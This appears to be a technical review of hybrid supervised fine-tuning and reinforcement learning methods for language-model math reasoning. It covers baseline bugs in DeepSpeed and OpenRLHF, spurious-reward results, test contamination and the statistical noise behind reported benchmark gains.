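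On-policy distillation normally requires a second, usually larger model throughout training, as *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) points out. *Self-distillation* instead uses a copy of the student as the teacher and gives it extra information, such as a correct solution. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, the copy's scores determine only the size of each token's update, while the reward determines the direction. In *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (2026), the copy is given a stronger model's solution and then scores the student's rollouts. This works even if the stronger model has a different vocabulary or its probabilities are unavailable, as DeepSeek-R1's were for LUFFY.

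Bridged self-distillation applies the copy's guidance only to unsuccessful rollouts. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) supports this choice. It estimated which change to each token's probabilities would most improve the student's chance of a correct answer, then measured how closely the teacher's signal matched this estimate. The signal matched much more reliably on wrong solutions than on correct ones, where it was mostly noise. A stronger external teacher was better than self-distillation only for the larger student.

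## Do hybrid methods beat supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning?

A developer with a set of expert solutions doesn't need a hybrid method to use them. The standard alternative is *SFT-then-RL*, which runs SFT on the expert solutions and then ordinary reinforcement learning on the resulting model. Most papers that introduce a hybrid method report beating it. The comparison that Yan and colleagues made on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is especially important because later papers reused its baseline scores:

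| Training | Six mathematics benchmarks | ARC-Challenge, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| SFT-then-RL | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| On-policy reinforcement learning | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| SFT | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Oat-Zero, an earlier published model | 43.7 | 45.2 |

The abstract reports an average gain of 6.4 points in mathematics. This is LUFFY's lead over Oat-Zero, the best earlier model in the comparison, which another team had trained with reinforcement learning on different problems. Yan and colleagues' own on-policy run used the same problems and code as LUFFY but none of DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It beat Oat-Zero by 1.8 points, so LUFFY's lead over it is 4.6 points. SFT-then-RL did use DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and LUFFY's lead over it is only 1.9 points. More than half of that lead comes from OlympiadBench, and on Minerva LUFFY was 2.2 points behind SFT-then-RL.

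The SRFT abstract uses a similar baseline. Fu and colleagues report a 9.0% improvement over "zero-RL" methods, which apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model without using expert solutions.

### Two bugs in the baselines

In April 2026, a team at the ETH AI Center in Zurich reported that even the 1.9-point lead was an artifact. Two software bugs had weakened the SFT model in LUFFY's comparison, and probably the SFT models in several other papers.

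The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. A batch of 64 long solutions is usually too large for a GPU's memory, so the training code splits it into micro-batches, calculates a gradient for each, and adds the gradients before changing the model's parameters. DeepSpeed can also save GPU memory by moving the optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes, to the computer's main processor. With this option on, DeepSpeed dropped the gradients of the intermediate micro-batches from the sum without warning.

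Suppose four micro-batches give gradients of +1, −3, −2 and +2 for one parameter. The average is −0.5. If the code loses the middle two, half of the solutions in the batch have no effect on the model. If it still divides by four, it gets +0.75, and the parameter moves in the wrong direction.

The second bug was in OpenRLHF, a training framework that uses DeepSpeed. Several GPUs share each batch, and the correct loss is the average over all their tokens. OpenRLHF instead averaged the tokens on each GPU and then averaged the GPUs. Suppose one GPU has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another has 900 with an average loss of 1.0. The correct average is (100 × 2.0 + 900 × 1.0)/1,000 = 1.1, but OpenRLHF's method gives (2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.5. Each token on the first GPU counts nine times as much as one on the second, so short solutions have too much influence.

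The Zurich team reproduced the problem in OpenRLHF. Fixing the DeepSpeed bug recovered most of the lost accuracy, and fixing the averaging recovered the rest. The SFT model then matched one trained with verl, a framework with independent code. This is good evidence that the bugs caused the low scores. DeepSpeed's developers have since accepted the team's fix.

The bugs weakened the baselines but not the hybrid methods. Yan and colleagues trained their SFT baseline in OpenRLHF, while the hybrid methods ran on reinforcement learning code without these bugs. SFT-then-RL was also affected, because its RL stage started from the weakened SFT model.

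The errors also spread between papers. Prefix-RFT took its SFT baselines from LUFFY's paper, which explains why some later papers report identical scores. The Zurich team had to assume that the bug applied to ReLIFT and HPT. ReLIFT used Llama-Factory for SFT, which also relies on DeepSpeed, but its exact settings are not public, and the HPT paper doesn't describe its SFT setup. SRFT's baseline had a different weakness, a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers used.

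### The corrected scores

Here are the corrected results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B beside the scores that the hybrid papers reported:

| Training | Average on six mathematics benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| SFT, original baseline | 44.1 |
| SFT-then-RL, original baseline | 48.2 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 |
| SFT, corrected | 52.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 |
| SFT-then-RL, corrected | 57.0 |

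Correcting SFT raised its score by 8.1 points, more than four times LUFFY's original lead over SFT-then-RL. Without reinforcement learning, corrected SFT beat LUFFY and Prefix-RFT and came within one point of the other two hybrids. With reinforcement learning added, it led the best hybrid by 3.8 points.

By comparison, the choice among hybrid losses seems to matter little. When Zhong and colleagues replaced MOER's loss with LUFFY's, its average fell from 49.1 to 48.2, and with CHORD's it fell to 48.9. They describe all of these losses as softened forms of SFT. Their paper appeared six months after the Zurich report but still used the original baselines, so MOER's apparent advantage over SFT-then-RL disappears too.

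The results outside mathematics are closer. Corrected SFT-then-RL averaged 59.9 on ARC-Challenge, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, 15.1 points above the original baseline. It beat LUFFY and narrowly beat ReLIFT (59.5), but SRFT scored 62.5. The reinforcement learning stage was essential, since corrected SFT alone scored 24.6% on GPQA-Diamond, about the same as guessing, and 50 steps of reinforcement learning raised this to 39.6%. Yan and colleagues were right that SFT on mathematics can hurt performance elsewhere, but wrong that the damage persists after reinforcement learning.

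On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap in mathematics was much larger. SFT-then-RL averaged 43.7 on five benchmarks and SFT alone averaged 33.9, while the best hybrid, HPT, had a reported average of 21.5 and LUFFY scored 14.4. LUFFY did better than on-policy training on Llama, but these results suggest that a model this weak needs much more imitation than LUFFY provides.

The training rewards support the same conclusion. After SFT, Llama solved about 60% of its training problems at the start of reinforcement learning and kept improving. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, it never solved more than 30% in 500 steps. Most of the rollouts in these hybrid runs failed, so the reward provided little learning signal, and the expert solutions made up only part of each update. On Qwen, SFT-then-RL began reinforcement learning above 80%, a level neither hybrid reached.

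### What the two stages cost

The Zurich team estimated computation by counting arithmetic operations. For a model with N parameters, SFT takes about 6N operations per token. Reinforcement learning takes about 8N per token of each rollout, because the model has to generate each rollout before training on it. With eight rollouts of the same length as the expert solution, reinforcement learning on one problem takes 64/6 ≈ 11 times as much computation as one pass of SFT.

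They therefore tried a short second stage, with 50 steps instead of 500 and a learning rate five times higher. The resulting model averaged 55.6 in mathematics, still 2.4 points above SRFT. Three passes of SFT took 2.43 × 10¹⁹ operations and the 50 steps took 1.20 × 10¹⁹, for a total of 3.63 × 10¹⁹, compared with 6.65 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.76 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT.

This is a fairer comparison with the hybrids than the headline score of 57.0. If the longer run's answers had the same average length, its 500 steps would bring the total to about 14.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, more than twice LUFFY's. The extra computation raised the score by 1.4 points.

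LUFFY's paper reported the opposite ranking on compute, with 616 GPU-hours for LUFFY and 1,040 for SFT-then-RL. Yan and colleagues attributed the difference to the long answers that models write after SFT, which slow every rollout. In the corrected run, answers started at around 5,000 tokens, but reinforcement learning shortened them to about 3,700. When Yan and colleagues trained LUFFY for 1,040 GPU-hours, its average rose only to 50.4. Operation counts don't translate directly into running time, because GPUs generate text less efficiently than they train on it, but this difference should favor SFT followed by 50 steps of reinforcement learning, which uses the fewest rollouts.

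### How far does the correction reach?

The Zurich team's reruns of hybrid methods used one random seed each and scored below the published results, so the published scores are the fairer comparison on Qwen. On Llama, the published scores for HPT, SRFT and Prefix-RFT came from runs with different prompts, which can greatly affect a base model's score. The LUFFY and ReLIFT scores avoid this problem but appear to come from the team's reruns. The 22.2-point lead over HPT is therefore a rough estimate, although a better prompt would have to double HPT's score to close the gap.

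The corrected runs covered two models, trained only on mathematics, and had about 46,000 expert solutions, enough for a full SFT stage. Hybrids might still help when there are very few expert solutions. In its own comparison, PrefixRL beat SFT-then-RL with only 1,000 stored solutions to very hard problems. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) tested hybrids with 128 demonstrations. In those tests, HPT did better when it always used SFT on the demonstrated problems than when it also used reinforcement learning on them, so its switching rule did not help.

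An independent study reached a similar conclusion before the bugs became known. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT on up to 889,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions with reinforcement learning and hybrid methods, which used 37,000 problems. In preliminary tests, the hybrids had performed worse when trained on the full set.

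| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 74.3 (estimated limit) | 3.0 |
| LUFFY | 72.7 (estimated limit) | 8.5 |
| HPT | Below plain GRPO | 12.2 |
| SFT on 1,000 solutions | 74.1 | 24.2 |
| SFT on 889,000 solutions | 76.9 | 67.7 |
| SFT on 889,000 solutions, then reinforcement learning | 78.1 | 68.7 |

The estimated limits present the methods favorably, because Ding and colleagues fitted a curve to each run and calculated where it would level off with unlimited training. The Qwen scores are also closer together than they would be on harder tests, because 1,317 of the 2,157 problems in the average come from GSM8K, an easier test.

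The largest SFT run had 24 times as many expert solutions as the hybrids, so its lead doesn't show which method makes better use of the same data. The run with 1,000 carefully chosen solutions is more informative because it had far fewer expert solutions than either hybrid. It still beat LUFFY's estimated limit on Qwen and doubled HPT's score on Llama.

Hybrids did have an advantage early in training. On Qwen2.5-7B, LUFFY and Prefix-RFT rose quickly to around 71.5, as did plain GRPO, while SFT on the large dataset had reached only 69.8 with the same compute. LUFFY and HPT also learned efficiently on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model used in most hybrid papers, but HPT lost this advantage on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

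### When to end the first stage

SFT-then-RL also requires choosing when to switch from imitation to RL. Ding and colleagues chose this point by tracking the SFT loss on 199 held-out solutions, and found that it was usually best to switch once the loss had come within 2% of its minimum. With the largest dataset, switching after a tenth of the best amount of SFT lowered the estimated performance limit of the RL stage from 84.0 to 80.7. Switching too late could also lower this limit. On a dataset of 102,000 easy solutions, it fell rapidly once the loss had risen at least 10% above its minimum.

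The model's accuracy after SFT is a less reliable guide. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) cites several studies in which a high SFT score did not predict a high score after reinforcement learning. Small datasets can be misleading in this way. SFT on 1,000 solutions brought Qwen to 74.1 with about one seventy-fifth of the computation that the largest dataset needed, but it improved little after that. Across datasets, the lowest SFT loss on the held-out solutions predicted the final limit well (correlation −0.92).

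### A hybrid stage after SFT

The Zurich team acknowledged that hybrid training might still help if it started from a properly trained SFT model. None of the papers they examined had tried this, because those papers present their methods as replacements for the two-stage procedure. Ding and colleagues did start SRFT from a fully trained SFT model, and it failed to converge stably, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning from the same model worked. But the failure may be due to the SRFT code they used, which came from the HPT team. The few-shot study reports that SRFT training with that code constantly collapsed.

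Better evidence comes from a different task, teaching a model new facts. In *From Memorization to Absorption*, Hou, An and colleagues (2026) first used SFT to train Qwen3-4B on short questions and answers about a set of documents. With the documents in its prompt, the model then wrote more varied questions and a "golden" answer to each. Finally, they used a hybrid method called Golden-GRPO to train the model to answer these questions without the documents.

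For each question, Golden-GRPO puts the golden answer in a group with eight rollouts. An answer can score up to 2 points: 0.5 for the correct format, up to 0.5 for overlap with the golden answer's wording, and 1 for containing the key fact. Suppose the golden answer scores 2 and all eight rollouts score only the 0.5 for format. The group's mean is (2 + 8 × 0.5)/9 ≈ 0.67, so the golden answer's advantage is +1.33 and each rollout's is −0.17.

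The training code multiplies the ordinary SFT gradient by this advantage, with no importance ratio, so the update is much stronger than LUFFY's for tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. As in LUFFY, the update weakens as the rollouts improve.

Hou, An and colleagues tested the method on two sets of documents. BLANK contains facts that are new to the model, and COUNTER contains altered facts that contradict what the model believes, such as a different maker for a well-known video game. They also replaced the last stage with three alternatives:

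| Last stage, after the same SFT | BLANK | COUNTER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More SFT, on the new questions | 14.1% | 19.4% |
| GRPO | 1.8% | 14.2% |
| LUFFY | 20.4% | 29.6% |
| Golden-GRPO | 35.1% | 43.7% |

Golden-GRPO's advantage was mostly on questions that combine several facts. Self-Tuning, the strongest competing SFT method, answered 54.5% of single-fact questions on BLANK, slightly more than Golden-GRPO's 52.5%. On questions that required an inference, such as someone's age at the time of an appointment, Golden-GRPO scored 31.7% and Self-Tuning scored 7.1%. More training didn't help the competing methods catch up on COUNTER, where they stopped improving after about 15 of 50 passes through the data.

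This is the clearest case so far for a hybrid stage after SFT. The standard sequence fails badly here, with the model scoring 5.3% on single-fact questions about BLANK after GRPO, down from 11.4% before any training. Trial and error can improve a model's reasoning, but it can't teach the model a fact such as a person's birthplace. Rewards for format and wording may have taught the model to write plausible answers without the facts.

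The comparison with more SFT is weaker. Hou, An and colleagues kept noisy questions in the new set because they expected reinforcement learning to tolerate them. They say such questions would mislead SFT, so cleaner data might have raised the SFT score. The advantage was also much smaller on Llama-3.2-3B, where the full procedure averaged 30.5% on COUNTER, compared with 27.2% for Self-Tuning.

Work on medical models also suggests that LUFFY scored lower because its updates for unlikely words are weak. In a small experiment with an invented medical fact, *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) found that reinforcement learning alone failed because the model never saw the fact. Standard hybrid training stayed near zero even though the teacher's answers contained it.

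### Does SFT only memorize?

Many papers justify adding reinforcement learning, either in a hybrid method or as a second stage, by saying that SFT memorizes while reinforcement learning generalizes. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave SFT too little data. GRPO typically trains on eight rollouts per problem, while SFT often trains on one solution per problem.

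One study trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. GRPO raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did about as well as GRPO in mathematics but worse on the other tasks. For SFT, solutions written by the GRPO-trained model worked better than those by Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and a mixture of 70% from the GRPO-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B worked best.

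The researchers then gave SFT as many correct solutions to each problem as GRPO had produced, about 39,000 in total, and SFT's average on the other tasks came close to GRPO's. When they added 98,000 incorrect solutions to match GRPO's total number of rollouts, the two averages were about equal. With the same amount of data, 90% from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, SFT did better than GRPO.

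Surprisingly, imitating wrong solutions helped. Hou, Zhang and colleagues suggest that many wrong solutions contain useful steps before the mistake. They also used a language model to label the solution methods in the data and found 138, most of them rare. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods. Models trained on these datasets used the rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro and solved more questions with them.

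In their mathematical model, each question has K correct methods. SFT learns to use a method on unfamiliar problems if the method appears in at least 1/log K of the training solutions, but not if it appears in 1/K or less. With 100 methods and natural logarithms, these thresholds are 22% and 1%. Reinforcement learning learns all the methods equally well in this model. Real GRPO runs tend to concentrate on a few solutions, so the model probably overstates the advantage of reinforcement learning.

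The experiment shows that SFT can generalize, but not that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, because the best training data came mostly from a model that GRPO had already trained. Some of the differences between models may also reflect formatting. The SFT model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, far below the 10% expected from guessing. GRPO's score of 45.7% may therefore be due in large part to clearer final answers.

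### What developers do

Developers of large open models generally use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning. Ding and colleagues cite Qwen, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, also begins with SFT and then uses reinforcement learning for reasoning, instruction following and coding. Its SFT stage made three passes through the data and took about 13 days on 64 computing nodes, the largest single use of compute that the developers could account for. The total compute for SFT can therefore still be large, even though each solution takes little.

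Adding another form of reinforcement learning to the sequence doesn't always help either. Some expert text gives answers without the reasoning behind them. *Next-chunk reasoning RL* trains a model to reason before predicting the next passage of such text, and rewards predictions that are close to the actual passage. In *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026), models trained this way averaged 64.2 on six sets of competition problems after a final stage of ordinary reinforcement learning. Models trained with a mixed form of SFT before the same final stage averaged 67.4. Next-chunk reasoning RL also used more than 60 times as many GPU-hours as SFT on the same text.

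## Why do reported gains differ so much between studies?

Software bugs lowered the baseline scores that hybrid methods were compared against, and weak judges inflated the gains from some rubric rewards. Results can also differ widely when the code and the judge are sound. The same reward can greatly improve one model and do nothing for another, and a large gain on a 30-question test can come from luck.

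### Rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the outcome reward with progressively worse signals. The random reward gave each solution a 1 or a 0 with equal probability, whatever it contained. For the incorrect reward, the team found the model's most common answer to each training problem, kept the problems where that answer was wrong, and rewarded solutions that reached it. All of these rewards raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, which started at 49.4%:

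| Solutions that earn the reward | Gain in points |
| --- | --- |
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those with the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those with a known incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those with any answer in a box | 13.8 |

On OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, only the correct-answer reward produced a substantial gain (15.5 points). Random and incorrect rewards did not improve most Llama and OLMo models. Almost any reward could therefore look effective in a study that uses only Qwen models, unless the study includes a random reward as a baseline.

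Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math often wrote Python code in its answers even before training. 65% of its MATH-500 answers included code, and because it couldn't run the code, it wrote the output itself. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for the others, but that doesn't fit the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more.

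Shao and colleagues got much of the gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B without training. They made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised the model's score to 64.4% but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code explains only part of the gain, though. When they withheld the reward from any solution containing the word "python", the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect reward raised the MATH-500 score as much as before.

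### How can random rewards change a model in one direction?

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping lets random rewards push the policy in a consistent direction, even though every rollout's advantage averages zero. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two tokens and a clipping range of 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. Above 0.6, positive advantages stop contributing while negative ones still do, so the average update pushes the probability back down. Below 0.4, the average update pushes it up. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach. The average update can therefore push its probability up after a fall but never down after a rise, so random rewards tend to reinforce what the policy already does most often.

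When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, some runs improved and others declined. They left the mechanism open in the first version of their paper, but presented clipping as the explanation in the abstract they revised in February 2026. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a simple choice problem with no language model. GRPO favored options that were already likely, while REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, did not. They also found that training on random rewards could considerably lower a language model's reasoning scores.

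Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject the clipping explanation. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The runs are better evidence against a simple clipping explanation than this calculation, which compares sizes and ignores direction. With random rewards, the larger part averages out to zero over many updates, while a small consistent bias can add up.

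Chen and colleagues instead propose that random rewards harm strong models less. If n of G rollouts are correct, correct rewards would give those rollouts a total advantage of n(G − n)/G, and random rewards lose all of it on average. With 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The average push toward correct answers is still zero in both cases, so the formula can explain why training is steadier for strong models but not why their accuracy rises.

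### Remembered test questions

Qwen's training data may also have included the test questions, which is called *contamination*. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, Qwen completed none word for word and answered only 2% correctly. It also completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems but none from AIME 2025 and almost none from Minerva, so the risk of contamination differs greatly between common benchmarks.

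Wu and colleagues then tested spurious rewards on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which Qwen couldn't have memorized. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these largely disappeared on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. They conclude that contamination is the main reason for the gains on MATH-500.

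This is strong evidence that random rewards don't teach mathematics in general, but the experiment changed the task as well as removing contamination, and long arithmetic may not benefit from habits such as writing Python. The AIME results are closer to a direct test. Random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which is newer than Qwen's training data, rewards not based on the correct answer changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

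Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't explain all of the gains, because random rewards also helped a Llama model that had trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training collapsed. However, they describe this model's base and teacher as contaminated too. The starting score is also suspiciously low, since another team measured a much smaller model of the same kind at 84.9%. Chen and colleagues limited training solutions to 8,192 tokens, while the other team allowed 32,768 in its tests, so some of the gain may have come from finishing more answers within the token limit.

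*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network, which it says switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. Training could also have fixed the format or the reasoning on those questions, so this criterion assumes much of what the paper sets out to explain.

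### A starting score that is too low

An unsuitable prompt can make the original model look worse than it is. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3% on MATH-500, 14.9 points above the starting score in *Spurious Rewards*. If the scores after training stayed the same, the gain from random rewards would shrink from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 14.2.

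In *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular reinforcement learning papers and found that most had underreported the original model's score. In several cases, the score reported for the trained model was lower than the original model's score in a proper evaluation. A commenter on the LessWrong version pointed out that better evaluation might raise the trained models' scores too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu agreed that both models should ideally be evaluated the same way.

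Wu and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing Qwen2.5-Math-7B without its chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The untrained model did much better without the template, and most of its apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought it up to that level. Similarly, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4%, almost as much as training on random rewards.

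### Luck on a test with 30 questions

If a model with 20% accuracy answers each of AIME's 30 questions once, the standard error of its score is

√(0.2 × 0.8/30) ≈ 0.073

or about 7 points. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the model's true accuracy on questions of this kind. Scores of 13% and 27% would therefore both be unremarkable. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 10 points if the errors in their scores are independent.

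Averaging 32 attempts per question, as avg@32 does, removes only part of this error. Suppose the model solves each of ten questions 60% of the time and never solves the other 20. Luck in sampling gives a single pass a standard error of 5.2 points, which avg@32 cuts to 0.9. But another set of 30 questions might have included seven or 13 that the model could solve. This variation has its own standard error of 5.2 points, which more attempts at the same questions can't reduce. With both sources included, avg@32 lowers the total standard error only from 7.3 points to 5.2.

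Testing two models on the same questions cancels some of the error from the choice of questions, but not much of it if one method works unusually well on a few of them. This limitation matters for Critique-GRPO because most of its gain on Qwen2.5-7B came from AMC23 and AIME24.

### Seeds and decoding settings

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured this noise by testing the same models with different random seeds, the numbers that initialize random sampling. R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Across nine models, they report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on the three tests. The largest of these are probably ranges between runs, because the standard deviation of independent passes over 30 questions can't exceed 9.1 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for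 small tests. Repeating the test with different seeds measures how much a finished model's score varies, but not how much the results would differ if the model were trained again.

Settings that papers often don't report mattered just as much. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, moved average scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens, moved them by up to 8 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points.

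The team then retested published models with the same software and ten seeds for AIME:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, before reinforcement learning | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before reinforcement learning | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |

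Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. They confirmed DeepScaleR's gains. Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on AIME 2024 and almost nothing on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting. Contamination of AIME 2024 could produce the same pattern.

The abstract of *A Sober Look* describes the improvements from reinforcement learning as modest. That description fits most models that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, but Oat-Zero's gain of 15.1 points on MATH-500 is large and far exceeds the noise.

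### Unequal numbers of attempts

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that many reported gains are exaggerated because the trained model gets more attempts at each problem than the original model. A model that solves every problem 20% of the time has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@8 of 83%, so comparing eight attempts after training with one attempt before it could show a gain of 63 points even if training had no effect. They recommend plotting the accuracy of both models against the number of attempts, with the same settings for each.

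They also retested published models on AIME 2024 with avg@32 and the same settings for every model. Open-RS3's score fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%, close to the 29.7% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured. Polaris-7B's score fell from a reported 72.6% to 66.5%, while the DAPO model's rose from 50.0% to 51.6%.

This table shows that scores depend on how researchers measure them, but it isn't direct evidence about unequal budgets. It includes only trained models, so it can't show how their lead over the original models changes. Pass@1, avg@32 and avg@64 also have the same expected value, so the large drops must come from chance or from differences in prompts, decoding settings or answer checking.

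Scores can also rise because a model attempts more questions. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 unanswered, and a version trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning left 103. On the questions that all the compared models attempted, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.0%. SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had almost the same effect, so the problem is not limited to reinforcement learning.

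### Which problems count as hard?

Several hybrid methods use expert solutions only when all eight rollouts fail, and many papers report results on problems that the original model "couldn't solve". Both depend on a small sample of attempts. Suppose 100 problems each have a 10% success rate. The model will fail all eight attempts on about 43 of them. If researchers label those 43 unsolvable and test the same model again, it will solve more than half of them at least once in eight new attempts. Researchers who ran the second test only after training could mistake this for learning.

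*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) measured how unstable the label "hard" is, using Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1,023 MATH problems. It called a problem hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of its attempts. Agreement between two independent evaluations was the number of problems that were hard in both, divided by the number that were hard in at least one. The predicted agreement was 0.63 with eight attempts per problem, 0.73 with 16 and 0.80 with about 40. Reaching 0.90 would take a projected 242 attempts.

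The rule for combining training runs mattered even more. Yulin Chen, He He and Chen Zhao had earlier identified "unlearnable" problems, which a model sometimes solves but barely improves on. Their rule drops a problem if it earns no reward in at least one run. When Chakma and colleagues applied this rule to five runs, 74 problems remained. Dropping only the problems that earned no reward in any of the five runs left 228. The model also improved on the original "unlearnable" problems, at about a third of the rate for learnable ones.

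Unstable labels don't necessarily harm training. Chakma and colleagues trained models with two selection rules. One rule removed 5.0% of the usable training signal and the other removed 27.6%, but final accuracy differed by less than a point. The experiment was too small to rule out a difference of that size, and it used only one very small model. Unstable labels pose a clearer risk to claims about which problems a method has taught a model to solve.

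### How much the starting model leaves to gain

With success rate p on a problem, GRPO gets a mixed group of G rollouts, and therefore a learning signal, with probability 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. In LUFFY, where an expert solution joins seven rollouts, the expert's average advantage is 7(1 − p)/8. For groups of eight:

| Success rate at the start | Groups GRPO can learn from | Average advantage of LUFFY's expert solution | Largest possible gain |
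| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8% | 0.87 | 99 points |
| 20% | 83% | 0.70 | 80 points |
| 50% | 99% | 0.44 | 50 points |
| 80% | 83% | 0.18 | 20 points |
| 99% | 8% | 0.01 | 1 point |

Reinforcement learning alone should therefore add the most in the middle of the range. Expert data can add the most near the bottom, where the policy finds few solutions on its own, and neither can add much near the top.

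The MATH-500 scores in *A Sober Look* roughly follow this pattern. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 3.3% to 12.0%, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 51.7% to 73.5%, and R1-Distill-1.5B from 84.9% to 87.8% in the DeepScaleR run. The models also differed in training methods and data, so their starting scores are only one possible reason their gains differed. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise proposes that studies reach conflicting conclusions because some models already suit the task better than others.

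Two models with the same average accuracy can benefit very differently from GRPO. A model with 50% accuracy might solve every problem half the time, in which case nearly every group is useful to GRPO. Or it might always solve half of the problems and never the rest, in which case no group is useful and only outside help can improve it. Studies should therefore report how success rates vary across their training problems as well as the average.

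### Reading a claim of "+6 points"

Suppose an abstract says that a new hybrid method "improves reasoning by +6 points on AIME 2024". The rest of this invented paper supplies the details:

| Fact to find | What the paper reports | What it means for the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative or absolute change | Accuracy rises from 20% to 26% | The gain is absolute and equals 1.8 questions. A relative gain of 6% would be only 1.2 points. |
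| Comparator | The 20% is the untrained model; GRPO on the same problems reaches 24% | The new method adds 2 points to ordinary reinforcement learning. |
| Seeds | Three training runs score 24%, 26% and 28%; three GRPO runs score 22%, 24% and 26% | The 2-point lead has a standard error of about 1.6 points, before counting the choice of questions. |
| Model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B only | The model may remember some of the test. AIME 2025 and a Llama model would be better checks. |
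| Data | The method uses 45,000 expert solutions; GRPO uses none | The lead may come from the solutions rather than the method. |
| Compute | The method takes twice as many GPU-hours; GRPO reaches 25% when it runs as long | The lead at equal compute is 1 point. |

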